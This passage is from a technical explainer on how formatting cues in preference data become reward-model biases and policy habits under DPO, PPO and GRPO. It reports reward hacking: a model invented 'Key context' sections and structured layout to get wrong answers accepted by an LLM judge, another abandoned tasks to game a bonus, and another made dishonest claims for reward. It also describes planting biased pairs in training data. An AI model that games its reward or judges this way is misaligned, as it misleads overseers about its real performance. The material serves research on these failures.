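The linear approximation requires margins much smaller than 1, but the margins in the worked example go above 2. At $p=0.5$, a formatted pair with better content has a margin of 2.29. The factor $1-\sigma(z)$ is then 0.09, but the linear approximation gives −0.07. The linearized version therefore pushes a margin back down once it passes 2, which the real loss never does. In their linear experiments, Moya and colleagues found that the formula's predictions also failed for larger margins, and that adding second-order terms restored the agreement.

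Without the approximation, nothing stops the format weight. On every pair with the cue, the formatted answer is the preferred one, so a larger format weight always lowers the loss. The content weight does have a limit. The plain pairs include mistakes, and the loss on them is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual 80%:

$$\sigma(a)=0.8, \qquad a=\ln 4\approx 1.39$$

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, prove that gradient descent behaves this way in general. Their proof divides the data into a part that some combination of features can separate perfectly and a remainder that none can. The weights for the separable part grow like the logarithm of the number of steps, while those for the remainder converge to finite values. For any $p$ between 0 and 1, the format weight therefore grows without bound and the content weight settles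 near 1.39. Given enough steps, the formatted answer scores higher in every conflict pair, however rare the cue was in training.

If every pair has the cue, the whole dataset is separable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that no finite weights then minimize the loss, and only the direction of the weights converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that this direction has the largest margin on the worst-classified examples, and that convergence is very slow. Here it is the direction of formatting alone. The content weight settles near $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, half its value in the other case, rather than going to zero as it does in the linearized solution. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the direction result to a class of deep networks and observed growing margins in image classifiers.

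No developer trains forever, so the time these weights take to grow matters. The first step on the format weight is proportional to $p$. With a learning rate of 1, weights that start at zero and the whole dataset in every step, the format weight overtakes the content weight

- on the first step if every pair has the cue,
- on the fifth step if half of them do,
- after about 640 steps if 1% do.

In the 1% case, the content weight reaches 90% of its final value in about a dozen steps. After 100 steps, the format weight is only about 0.3 and the better plain answer still wins a conflict pair with a probability of about 0.75, so a developer who stopped training there would hardly notice the shortcut.

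A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Adding $0.005\,(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss gives a content weight of 1.3 and a format weight of 0.28 at $p=0.01$. At $p=0.5$, the same penalty gives weights of 1.1 and 2.7. Early stopping and regularization can therefore suppress a rare cue, but they have much less effect on a common one. In DPO, the loss on these data depends only on the product $\beta\tilde\theta$, so a larger format weight lowers the loss at any positive $\beta$, and $\beta$ doesn't act as a penalty on large weights.

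These results depend on formatted answers never losing. Suppose instead that, in a share $q$ of the pairs with the cue, the rejected answer has it, still independently of content. The format weight then has a finite optimum, which for the exact loss is

$$b=\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

and the content weight is again 1.39. If formatted answers lose 1% of the time, the format weight is 4.6. It equals the content weight when they lose 20% of the time, because the cue is then exactly as reliable as content, and it is zero at 50%. In the Skywork pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, the structured answer lost 34.5% of the time, which would mean a weight of 0.64. Structure and content are probably not independent in real data, so this is only a rough comparison. It does show that a perfect cue is an extreme case, and that a modest number of formatted losers changes the outcome more than any number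 of additional formatted winners.

### Networks learn simple features first

In the worked example, the learner receives content and formatting as two ready-made numbers. A real network has to compute both from text, and formatting is much easier to compute.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested what happens when predictive features differ in complexity. Each example in their synthetic data was a list of numbers, usually 50, and belonged to one of two classes. Any one of the numbers was enough to identify the class. One was simple, because a single threshold separated the classes. The others were complex, because the classes alternated in five or seven bands of values, so a classifier needed several thresholds.

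The researchers tested which features a trained network used by shuffling feature values across the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network to guessing, but shuffling all the complex ones together changed neither its predictions nor its confidence. This was still true with 249 complex features and only one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

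Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a car or truck in the other. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the digit was missing.

In the experiment most relevant to formatting, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings didn't change this. In the linearized theory, by contrast, a content feature that matched every label would get all the weight, as long as some pairs lacked the cue. Simplicity bias could therefore produce a formatting shortcut even when the labels are accurate and a few rejected answers are formatted.

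How far this carries over to language models is uncertain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch. A language model in post-training can already do much arithmetic and recall many facts, so for some prompts, correctness may be nearly as easy to read from its internal activity as the presence of a code block. For prompts it can't solve, the code block is likely to be far easier to read.

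### How one feature slows the learning of another

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for frequent features slowing down the learning of rarer ones. This happens in the DPO step because each pair's influence is proportional to $1-\sigma(z)$, whatever produced the margin $z$. Once formatting alone gives a pair a margin of 2, this factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, and at a margin of 4 it is 0.018. A pair that might have taught the policy something about century years then contributes almost nothing to the update of any weight.

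The worked example may understate the effect of formatting, because it treats content as a single feature that matters in every pair. Real content is more like thousands of features, each useful for only a few prompts. If a feature's first training update is proportional to how often it separates the two answers, formatting gets a much larger first update than any single piece of knowledge.

*Gradient Starvation* formally defines feature $i$ as starving feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the trained network's response to $j$. It proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength that occur together in the examples, assuming a very wide network that behaves almost linearly during training. It illustrates the idea with a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could learn from the book to play chess or to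 follow the arrows. Once it has learned to follow the arrows, its training error is zero, so it learns nothing more from the positions.

A second method in the Colored MNIST experiment shows that ordinary training had left useful information unused. The researchers added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming very confident from color alone. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network had still learned color. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading color, it scored 9.4%, the same as after ordinary training. But it had also learned the digits' shapes, which usually outweighed the color when both were present. The researchers used the test images to choose the settings for every method, so 68.4% is optimistic.

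The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of starvation. Color matched more of the training labels than shape could, so even a learner that weighed both correctly would have followed color when they disagreed. With the code block, too, label noise and starvation would both make the model rely on formatting, and the final model would look much the same whichever was responsible.

Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is one the developers want, ignoring weaker features keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set. In programming data, the answer usually belongs in a code block, so a policy that learns to use one early and learns nothing else will still format most answers correctly, although it may write bad code.

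### What pretraining adds

Before post-training, a language model has internal features for many properties of text, and some are much easier to use than others. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, studied how this affects DPO. They trained only the last layer of Llama-2-7B to answer "Yes" if a statement fitted a persona, such as an agreeable one, and "No" otherwise. They used sets of 1,000 statements, half of which fitted the persona.

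The pretrained model's internal representations of the two groups of statements were far apart for some personas and overlapped for others. Im and Li call this distance distinguishability. The training loss fell faster for the more distinguishable personas, and the weights of the last layer changed faster too. Im and Li's analysis explains this for at least the first training step, which is proportional to the difference between the average representations of the two groups. In the theory of Moya and colleagues, $\mu$ plays the role of this difference. If developers train several behaviors together, the ones with large differences contribute most to the shared update, and the model learns them first.

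Im and Li didn't test markup, and their model only answered "Yes" or "No". But their result suggests that a model trained with DPO would quickly learn to prefer code blocks if the pretrained model represents answers with and without them very differently. Such a difference seems likely, since the reward models studied in *SteerRM* had a feature specifically for double asterisks.

Pretraining probably also teaches a model to associate markup with particular kinds of text. Code blocks are common in software documentation and programming forums and rare in novels and letters. The internal feature that separates preferred from rejected answers may therefore be closer to "reads like technical documentation" than to "contains a code fence". A policy trained on such pairs could become more technical in tone, or use more headings and lists, even if code blocks were the only difference between the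 preferred and rejected answers.

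## How does reinforcement learning turn a small format bonus into a fixed habit?

When a reward model has learned to favor certain formatting, the policy can get about the same bonus on every prompt by adding that formatting. How often it does so after training depends on the size of the bonus, the strength of the KL penalty, how often the policy used the formatting before reinforcement learning, and how the algorithm turns rewards into updates.

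### The effect of a constant bonus on the format rate

The standard objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. Any difference in reward between two answers must then equal the difference in what the penalty charges for them, so $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ has the same value for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

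$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short formal proof. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Take two versions of an answer with the same content, one plain and one with a code block worth a bonus of $b$. Everything else in the formula cancels when one probability is divided by the other, and the bonus multiplies the odds of the formatted version by $e^{b/\beta}$. If formatted and plain answers are otherwise equally good, the same factor applies to the format rate as a whole. With $p$ for the rate before training and $p^*$ for the rate at the optimum,

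$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{b/\beta}$$

If a reference model formats 20% of its answers, the odds of formatting are 0.25. A bonus of 0.5 with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies those odds by $e^5\approx148$, which raises them to about 37 and the format rate to about 97%. The table shows other cases, all with $\beta=0.1$.

| Format rate before training | Bonus 0.1 | Bonus 0.5 | Bonus 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
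| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 40% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Before training, the rate of code blocks differs from prompt to prompt. The reference model might put a code block in half of its answers about software and in 1% of its letters of condolence. After training with a bonus of 0.5, most of the letters would have a code block too.

The KL penalty has so little effect here because the policy can format every answer without moving far from the reference model. It can drop the reference model's plain answers and keep the formatted 20% in their original proportions. The KL divergence of that policy is $\ln(1/0.2)\approx1.61$, so the penalty is 0.16, while the average bonus rises by 0.40. Becoming more accurate can require a much larger divergence. Suppose that on a hard question the reference model gives the right answer once in 100,000 attempts, and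 that a right answer earns 1.0, twice as much as the code block. The optimal policy would format 97% of its answers to this question and still get about 82% of them wrong. In practice, the trained policy would do worse, because a training run might never sample a right answer.

Without any penalty, the optimal format rate is 100% for any positive bonus. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing expected reward itself pushes a policy toward a single outcome, and that the KL penalty only opposes that push.

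Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured such a rise in a format rate in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be a helpful assistant, using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They did this with each of five reward models and with the average of the five. The share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50% with three of the reward models and with the average. If the reference policy wrote lists 8% of the time, as in the preferred answers it had learned from, the odds of a list rose by a factor of about 11.5. By the formula, a bonus of only 2.4 times the penalty coefficient would produce that increase.

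In their preference data, however, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so checking the data for a link between lists and labels would have found nothing. Averaging the reward models didn't help, because all of them scored lists too highly.

### Why GRPO can cancel the size of the bonus

The odds formula describes where training would end if it found the best policy. Real algorithms take many small steps. GRPO, an algorithm widely used for training on mathematics and code, can make a tiny bonus as influential as a large one.

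PPO trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the usual formula for the advantage of answer $i$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

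Consider eight answers to the question about February, all correct and each with a reward of 1. Two of them also have a code block, which earns 0.1 more. The mean is 1.025, so the formatted answers are 0.075 above it and the plain ones 0.025 below. The standard deviation is

$$s_r=\sqrt{\frac{2(0.075)^2+6(0.025)^2}{8}}\approx0.0433$$

Dividing by it gives the formatted answers an advantage of +1.73 and the plain ones −0.58. With a bonus of 0.01 or 10, the differences and the standard deviation would shrink or grow together and the advantages would be the same. In general, if a share $f$ of the group has the bonus, the advantages are

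$$A_{\text{formatted}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}},\qquad A_{\text{plain}}=-\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

and $b$ doesn't appear. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does in its derivations. The advantages are then +1.62 and −0.54, and the bonus cancels just the same.

In a group of eight plain answers, two correct and six wrong, the correct ones also get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. So GRPO reinforces a code block that earns 0.1 in one group as strongly as a correct answer that earns 1.0 in the other.

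The bonus matters much less when some answers are correct and others are wrong. Suppose four answers are correct and four are wrong, and one answer of each kind has a code block. The advantages are then +1.15 for the formatted correct answer, +0.95 for the plain correct ones, −0.85 for the formatted wrong one and −1.05 for the plain wrong ones. The code block adds 0.20 to the advantage, compared with 2.31 when all eight answers were correct. Correctness dominates the update, and a wrong answer loses probability even if it has a code block.

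Formatting therefore has most of its influence on prompts where the answers tie on content, either because the question is so easy that every answer is right or because it is so hard that every answer is wrong. In the second case, the policy learns to format its wrong answers. Such ties are common. *PAPO* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, about 40% of samples had an advantage of zero early in training and 69% later on. These samples don't change the policy when only correctness earns reward. If a developer adds a format bonus, however, every tied group that contains both formatted and plain answers produces a full-sized update toward formatting. This can get worse as the policy improves, because a policy that solves more of its training problems produces more ties.

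The same thing can happen with a reward model that has no explicit format bonus. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this in image generation, where reward models often give similar images nearly equal scores. Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences, and the policy then optimizes them. Scores from a reward model rarely tie exactly, though, and anything else that makes them differ also adds to the standard deviation, which reduces the effect of format. If random variation in the scores is ten times as large as the format bonus, the code block makes only a small difference to the advantage.

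### A test with a tenfold range of bonuses

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation with language models that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points and failure 0. At each step, the model also predicted what it would observe next, and it earned a bonus when its prediction was better than the one before. The bonus could add at most 0.1 points per episode, or 1% of the reward for success.

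By the end of training with this reward, the models made nearly perfect predictions but had stopped completing tasks. Reducing the coefficient of the extra reward from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference, as the formula predicts for groups in which every attempt fails. In all three runs, the largest advantages were between about 7 and 9, with no trend, and the final success rates were 0% or 1%. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to the level of training without the extra reward.

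This is good evidence that the size of a small bonus can cancel out in practice, although it comes from a preprint by one independent researcher. The collapse may not carry over to formatting, because putting a correct answer in a code block doesn't make it wrong. Prediction competed with the task because a model can make its observations easy to predict by doing nothing useful.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the group of eight correct answers, the advantages are then +0.075 for the two that earned the bonus and −0.025 for the other six, a tenth of what they would be if the same two answers had earned an extra 1.0. The bonus has a small effect again, but always in the same direction, so without a KL penalty the format rate still heads for 100%, only more slowly.

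### Why the change can be sudden and hard to reverse

GRPO can only compare formatting with plain text if a group contains both. At a format rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight have no formatted answer, so most prompts teach the policy nothing about the bonus. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the strength of the push for any choice between two kinds of answer. Without the division by the standard deviation, the expected push on the log-odds is proportional to

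$$h(1-h)\times(\text{difference in expected reward})$$

where $h$ is the probability of one of the two kinds. For a format bonus, $h$ is the format rate. The push at 50% is about 25 times as strong as at 1%. If each step changes the log-odds in proportion to this push, going from 1% to 10% takes about 3.6 times as many steps as going from 10% to 90%. On a graph, the format rate would seem flat for a long time and then shoot up, even though the reward never changed.

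*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a delay in an experiment that rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of its answers before training. That rate barely changed for 40 steps but reached 99.9% by the end. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and only reached 10%, while Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation before training, never learned to. Most chat models already use markdown often, so a low starting rate is unlikely to hold back training with a format bonus.

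Once the format rate is near 100%, groups with both kinds of answer are rare again. When all eight answers have a code block, the bonus has no effect on the advantages, but there are also no plain answers to compare with them. Because the policy almost never writes a plain answer, it could keep needless code blocks after a developer removed the bonus, or even if plain answers started to receive higher rewards. A KL penalty would counteract this to some extent by favoring the reference model's habits.

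Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments include a similar trap. In their main task, a 3-billion-parameter model had to say whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. Claiming that it followed earned some reward even without a valid proof. The model could earn more by saying that it didn't and listing everything that did follow, but only if a program accepted the list. When the sure reward was too attractive, the model nearly always claimed that the statement followed. In the collapsed runs at the edge of the range they tested, at most 3% of its answers were honest when the statement didn't follow. Bottman and Oblomkov judge these collapses to be permanent.

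Their work also suggests how a format bonus could spread between prompts. The odds formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. In a second task, two models had to say whether a program was correct or buggy, and support "buggy" with an input on which the program failed. Very high rewards for valid counterexamples made both models better at spotting buggy programs, but they also started to call correct programs buggy, which earned nothing. The share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80% to 45% in one model and from 74% to 52% in the other. By the same mechanism, a bonus for code blocks on programming questions could lead to code blocks in answers to calendar questions, even if they earned nothing there. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test formatting, and a model may find it easier to tell a programming question from a calendar question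 than a buggy program from a correct one.

### A judge that accepted wrong answers

In April 2026, Jinyan Su described an accidental case of reward hacking in a blog post, *When the Judge Gets Played*. The researchers wanted a mix of rewards that would teach a model to admit when a question has no answer without making it worse at mathematics or factual questions. They used GRPO to train each of four models with each of four reward mixes, for a total of sixteen runs. In one mix, all the training questions came from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise.

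Only one of the sixteen runs behaved strangely. Qwen3-4B, trained only on HotpotQA, showed no progress for about 400 steps. Then the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from about 30% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions used only for testing, it rose from about 5% to about 95%.

The researchers then checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference. About 40 of the 47 accepted answers therefore didn't contain it. Before training, the judge accepted 5.3% of the model's answers and 8.0% contained the reference, so the model hadn't learned more facts. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of the trained model's answers, and 16.0% contained the reference. Matching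 words is a rough test, since a right answer can use different words and a wrong one can mention the right name, but this is unlikely to explain differences of 25 and 35 percentage points.

Chance variation in the judge's grades can't explain it either. When the judge graded the same answers five more times, it accepted 32% to 34% of them on SimpleQA and 48.7% to 51.3% on HotpotQA. At least 95% of the answers got the same grade all five times.

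On HotpotQA, 59% of the trained model's answers had third-level headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. Its answers also used more bold text and lists, and were longer. 55% had a "Key context" section with invented information, compared with at most 13% in any other run.

To find out whether the layout had fooled the judge, the researchers had GPT-4o add headings, bullets and structure to the models' answers without changing what they said. The judge then graded them again. They repeated this with a different rewriter, which the post calls "GPT-5 (o3)", although GPT-5 and o3 are separate models. These are the shares that the judge accepted:

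| Version of Qwen3-4B | Questions | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by "GPT-5 (o3)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on mathematics only | SimpleQA | 3.3% | 14.7% | not reported |
| Trained on a mix of rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
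| Trained on a mix of rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

When GPT-4o rewrote the other models' answers, their scores rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. Su concludes that the judge is biased toward structured answers and that the model trained on HotpotQA gained little from rewriting because it was already exploiting this bias. Three of that model's four results fit this explanation, but its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points after rewriting, almost as much as the others'.

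The test also assumes that the rewriters didn't change the content. A model asked to tidy up a wrong answer may correct it, as GPT-4o corrected the spelling of film reviews in the *RATE* experiment. If the second rewriter knew more facts than GPT-4o, such corrections could also explain why the other models gained more from its rewrites. The post doesn't report how many rewritten answers contained the reference, which would have been easy to check. It would have been even better to rewrite the structured answers as plain prose and grade them again, as in RATE.

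After GPT-4o restructured them, the model's answers from before training scored 17.3% on SimpleQA, still 14 points below the trained model. Even if layout caused all of the gain from restructuring, much of the difference would remain unexplained. Some of it may come from the "Key context" sections, which are invented evidence rather than formatting, and the greater length of the answers could also have contributed. It is fairly clear that the policy learned to get wrong answers past a judge, but less clear that markup was the reason.

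GRPO would reinforce such a discovery. If seven answers to a hard question earn 0 and the judge mistakenly accepts an eighth with headings, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65. The long wait and sudden rise are also what the formula for the push predicts for a rare behavior. But the post doesn't show how often the model used headings at each stage of training, so readers can't tell whether the format rate and the judge's scores rose together.

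The post doesn't explain why the training curves reach about 95% on both sets of questions while the final samples have 31.3% and 50.7%. Su calls the final sample a cleaner snapshot, but sampling error with 150 questions is at most about 8 points, too little to explain the gap. The model may have lost some of the habit before training ended, or the two evaluations may have used different versions of the model, different settings for generating answers or different instructions for the judge. Depending on the explanation, the model either fooled the judge almost every time at its peak or never did so in more than about half of its answers.

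The evidence also comes from a single run. The researchers later replaced the judge's long instructions, which had worked examples and detailed rules for special cases, with five lines asking whether the answer means the same as the reference. They report seeing no reward hacking since, in many configurations. The new instructions may well be the reason, but with the old ones, reward hacking appeared in only one of the twelve runs whose reward included the judge's verdicts on HotpotQA. At that rate, another twelve runs with the old judge would have had about a 35% chance of showing none. The researchers don't mention repeating the original run with a new random seed, which would have shown whether the old judge reliably led to this behavior or the first run was a fluke.

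### Biases that the preference pairs never test

A reward model can also favor a format that never distinguished the two answers in any training pair. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can happen because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding five points to every answer to one prompt doesn't change the training loss, so the data don't determine the part of the score that all answers to that prompt share.

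This would be harmless if the extra points depended only on the prompt, but a reward model reads the prompt and the answer together. If every answer in the training pairs is the type of text the prompt requested, the reward model may learn to give the extra points to technology articles, whatever the prompt. The pairs would not correct this, because none has a technology article as the answer to an advertisement request. During reinforcement learning, the policy can then get the extra points by answering an advertisement request with a technology article.

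"Format" in this work means a type of text, such as a poem or a diary entry, not markup. One prompt in the paper asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model gave −3.01 to a technology article on the subject and −3.15 to an advertisement, so the wrong type of text scored 0.14 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds formula turns this small difference into a factor of about 4.

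However, the bonus varies by prompt. For a request to write a journal entry about the stars, the same reward model ranked the technology article last of five and a poem first, so a constant bonus for technology articles can't by itself explain the rankings for both prompts.

Wang, Shi and colleagues say that models they were training for commercial products tended to write in one format, whatever format the prompt requested. They don't report how often this happened. Their experiments show that reward models can rank the wrong type of text first, but not how much training on those scores changes a policy's behavior.

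The proposed remedy, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds a small component to the reward model that uses the prompt to predict the average score of answers to it. An extra term in the training loss pulls the scores toward this prediction. During reinforcement learning, the developers subtract the prediction from the score. In the healthy-eating example, the new reward model ranked the advertisement first, scoring it −4.19 and the technology article −5.76.

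Subtracting the prediction can't have changed the ranking of answers to the same prompt, because the prediction depends only on the prompt and so lowers all their scores by the same amount. In GRPO, the prediction would cancel out when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. Any improvement must come from the extra term in the loss, which changes what the reward model learns.

Adding that term also lowered accuracy on the chat section of a benchmark for reward models from 89.7% to 74.0%. Policies trained with the corrected scores did about two points better on two of four knowledge and reasoning tests, about the same on the third and slightly worse on the fourth. Their average score for conversation fell from 3.09 to 2.98. A version that also corrects for length raised it to 3.67 and kept most of the accuracy on chat. None of these tests measures the original problem, which was whether a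 policy writes the type of text the prompt requested.

The same gap could exist for code blocks. If both answers to every programming question in a dataset contain a code block and no other answers do, the pairs don't show whether a code block deserves extra points. A reward model might add them anyway, and the policy would earn them by putting a code block in its answer about February. This could partly explain why lists spread in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues even though they were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. But the policy learned to write lists despite a term in the reward models' loss that pulled the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. That term removes the freedom to add points to both answers in the training data.

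## What happened when researchers planted a formatting cue in training data?

Real preference data contain many cues at once, so researchers who want to study one can plant it themselves. They decide which answers contain it and how often, then compare the resulting model with one trained without the planted pairs.

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) found that even a few examples with a spurious pattern can lead a learned reward function to score that pattern highly. In one run, the phrase "in accordance with" started to appear often in the generated text. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues planted markup in training data instead.

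### A few hundred pairs among 71,600

The researchers took their baseline data from UltraFeedback. They kept the 71,600 pairs of answers whose scores differed by more than 1.0 and deleted every sample with the pattern they wanted to plant. They made the planted pairs the same way as their matched pairs, by removing bold text or lists from existing answers, and labeled the original "preferred" and the stripped version "rejected".

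They then mixed different amounts of planted data into the baseline and trained a reward model on each mixture for one epoch (one pass through the data), starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often the formatted version won in 200 matched pairs. The numbers of planted pairs are calculated on the assumption that the published percentages refer to the 71,600 baseline pairs.

| Planted pairs | Bold wins, after planting bold | List wins, after planting lists |
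|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| about 100 (0.14%) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| about 250 (0.35%) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| about 500 (0.70%) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| about 1,000 (1.40%) | not reported | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, the rise from 57.5% to 61.0% could be chance, but the rise to 88.0% is too large for that. For lists, the first 100 pairs produced most of the effect, and the later increases are small enough to be noise.

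In the simple theory of how models learn cues, the number of planted pairs affects how fast the format weight grows, but not its final value. The results for bold text fit this. Each training step used 128 pairs, so even the mixture with 500 planted pairs had on average fewer than one per step, and training may have stopped before the smaller doses had their full effect. The results for lists fit less well, because 100 pairs were nearly enough for the full effect. The reward model may have learned to recognize the fragments that a stripped list can leave. The test can't rule this out, because its pairs came from the same stripping procedure.

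Zhang and colleagues take the 57.5% in the first row as a sign that deleting all bold text from the data doesn't fully remove the preference for it. The figure is at the edge of what chance would produce. Their interpretation is plausible, though, because data without bold text can't correct a preference that the reward model inherits from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

They also trained a reward model on both patterns at once, with 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs. They used more list pairs because bold tended to dominate when the shares were equal. This reward model scored responses with bold text above their matched counterparts 83.0% of the time, and responses with lists 80.0% of the time.

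### From the reward model to the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. No training takes place. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers and the reward model biased toward both bold text and lists picked among them, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew. The share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The baseline reward model also raised both shares.

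Next, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with offline DPO, in which the model writes all its answers before training starts. The model wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. They did this with each of four reward models: the baseline, one biased toward bold, one toward lists, and one toward both. All four trained policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model.

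Llama-3-8B-Instruct already formats many of its answers, so for the main comparison they switched to a version of Llama-3-8B trained only on example answers, which almost never wrote in bold. They used the reward model with both biases and compared three methods:

- Offline DPO used 60,000 prompts at once.
- Online iterative DPO used the same prompts in three rounds of 20,000. After each round, the updated policy wrote the answers for the next.
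- PPO had the policy write new answers throughout training.

Offline and iterative DPO queried the reward model the same number of times. The table shows the share of answers with each format and scores on three quality tests. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare answers with those of a reference model and adjusts for length. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. The last two rows show earlier models by other teams, which started from the same model but used reward models without planted pairs.

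| Policy | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 64.0% |
| Earlier iterative DPO, nothing planted | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% | 64.0% |
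| Earlier PPO, nothing planted | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% | 67.7% |

Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 99 and the odds of a list by only 3.4, although the reward model chose bold and lists about equally often in matched pairs. The bonus for bold text may have been larger, since win rates don't measure the size of the bonus, or the policy may have had fewer good opportunities to add a list than to bold a phrase.

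The policy with 41.5% bold text was trained with a reward model that had learned from a larger set of ordinary preference data, with no planted pairs, yet it used more bold text than the policy trained on the planted cue. The table has no iterative run with the baseline reward model, so it can't show how much of the 26.9% came from the planted pairs. The reward-model experiment has the proper control and is much stronger evidence that a few hundred pairs can create a bias.

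### Why repeated rounds had more effect

After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had about as much format bias as offline DPO had after 60,000, so more pairs from the same starting model added little bias. Iterative DPO's greater bias came from the later rounds. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that online methods exploit the reward model's biases more efficiently because they keep exploring.

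A rough calculation shows how this could work for bold text. If the starting model uses bold in 0.37% of its answers and gives five answers per prompt, about 1.8% of prompts get at least one answer with bold text. In a round of 20,000 prompts, that is about 370 prompts from which the policy can learn that the reward model scores bold text higher. Once the rate of answers with bold text reaches 4.2%, the next round has about 3,900 such prompts. Offline DPO doesn't get this increase, because all its answers come from the starting model.

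But the two methods also differed in their reference models. In iterative DPO, the researchers replaced the reference model after each round, so the policy was penalized only for its drift since the last round, and each round could multiply the odds of bold text again. Fresh answers and an updated reference model would both raise the format rate, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The final rate was below the roughly 86% it would have reached if every round had multiplied the odds as much as offline DPO did.

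The comparison with PPO is even less controlled, because PPO used an initial KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, and the researchers matched the number of reward queries only between the two kinds of DPO.

### Other planted cues

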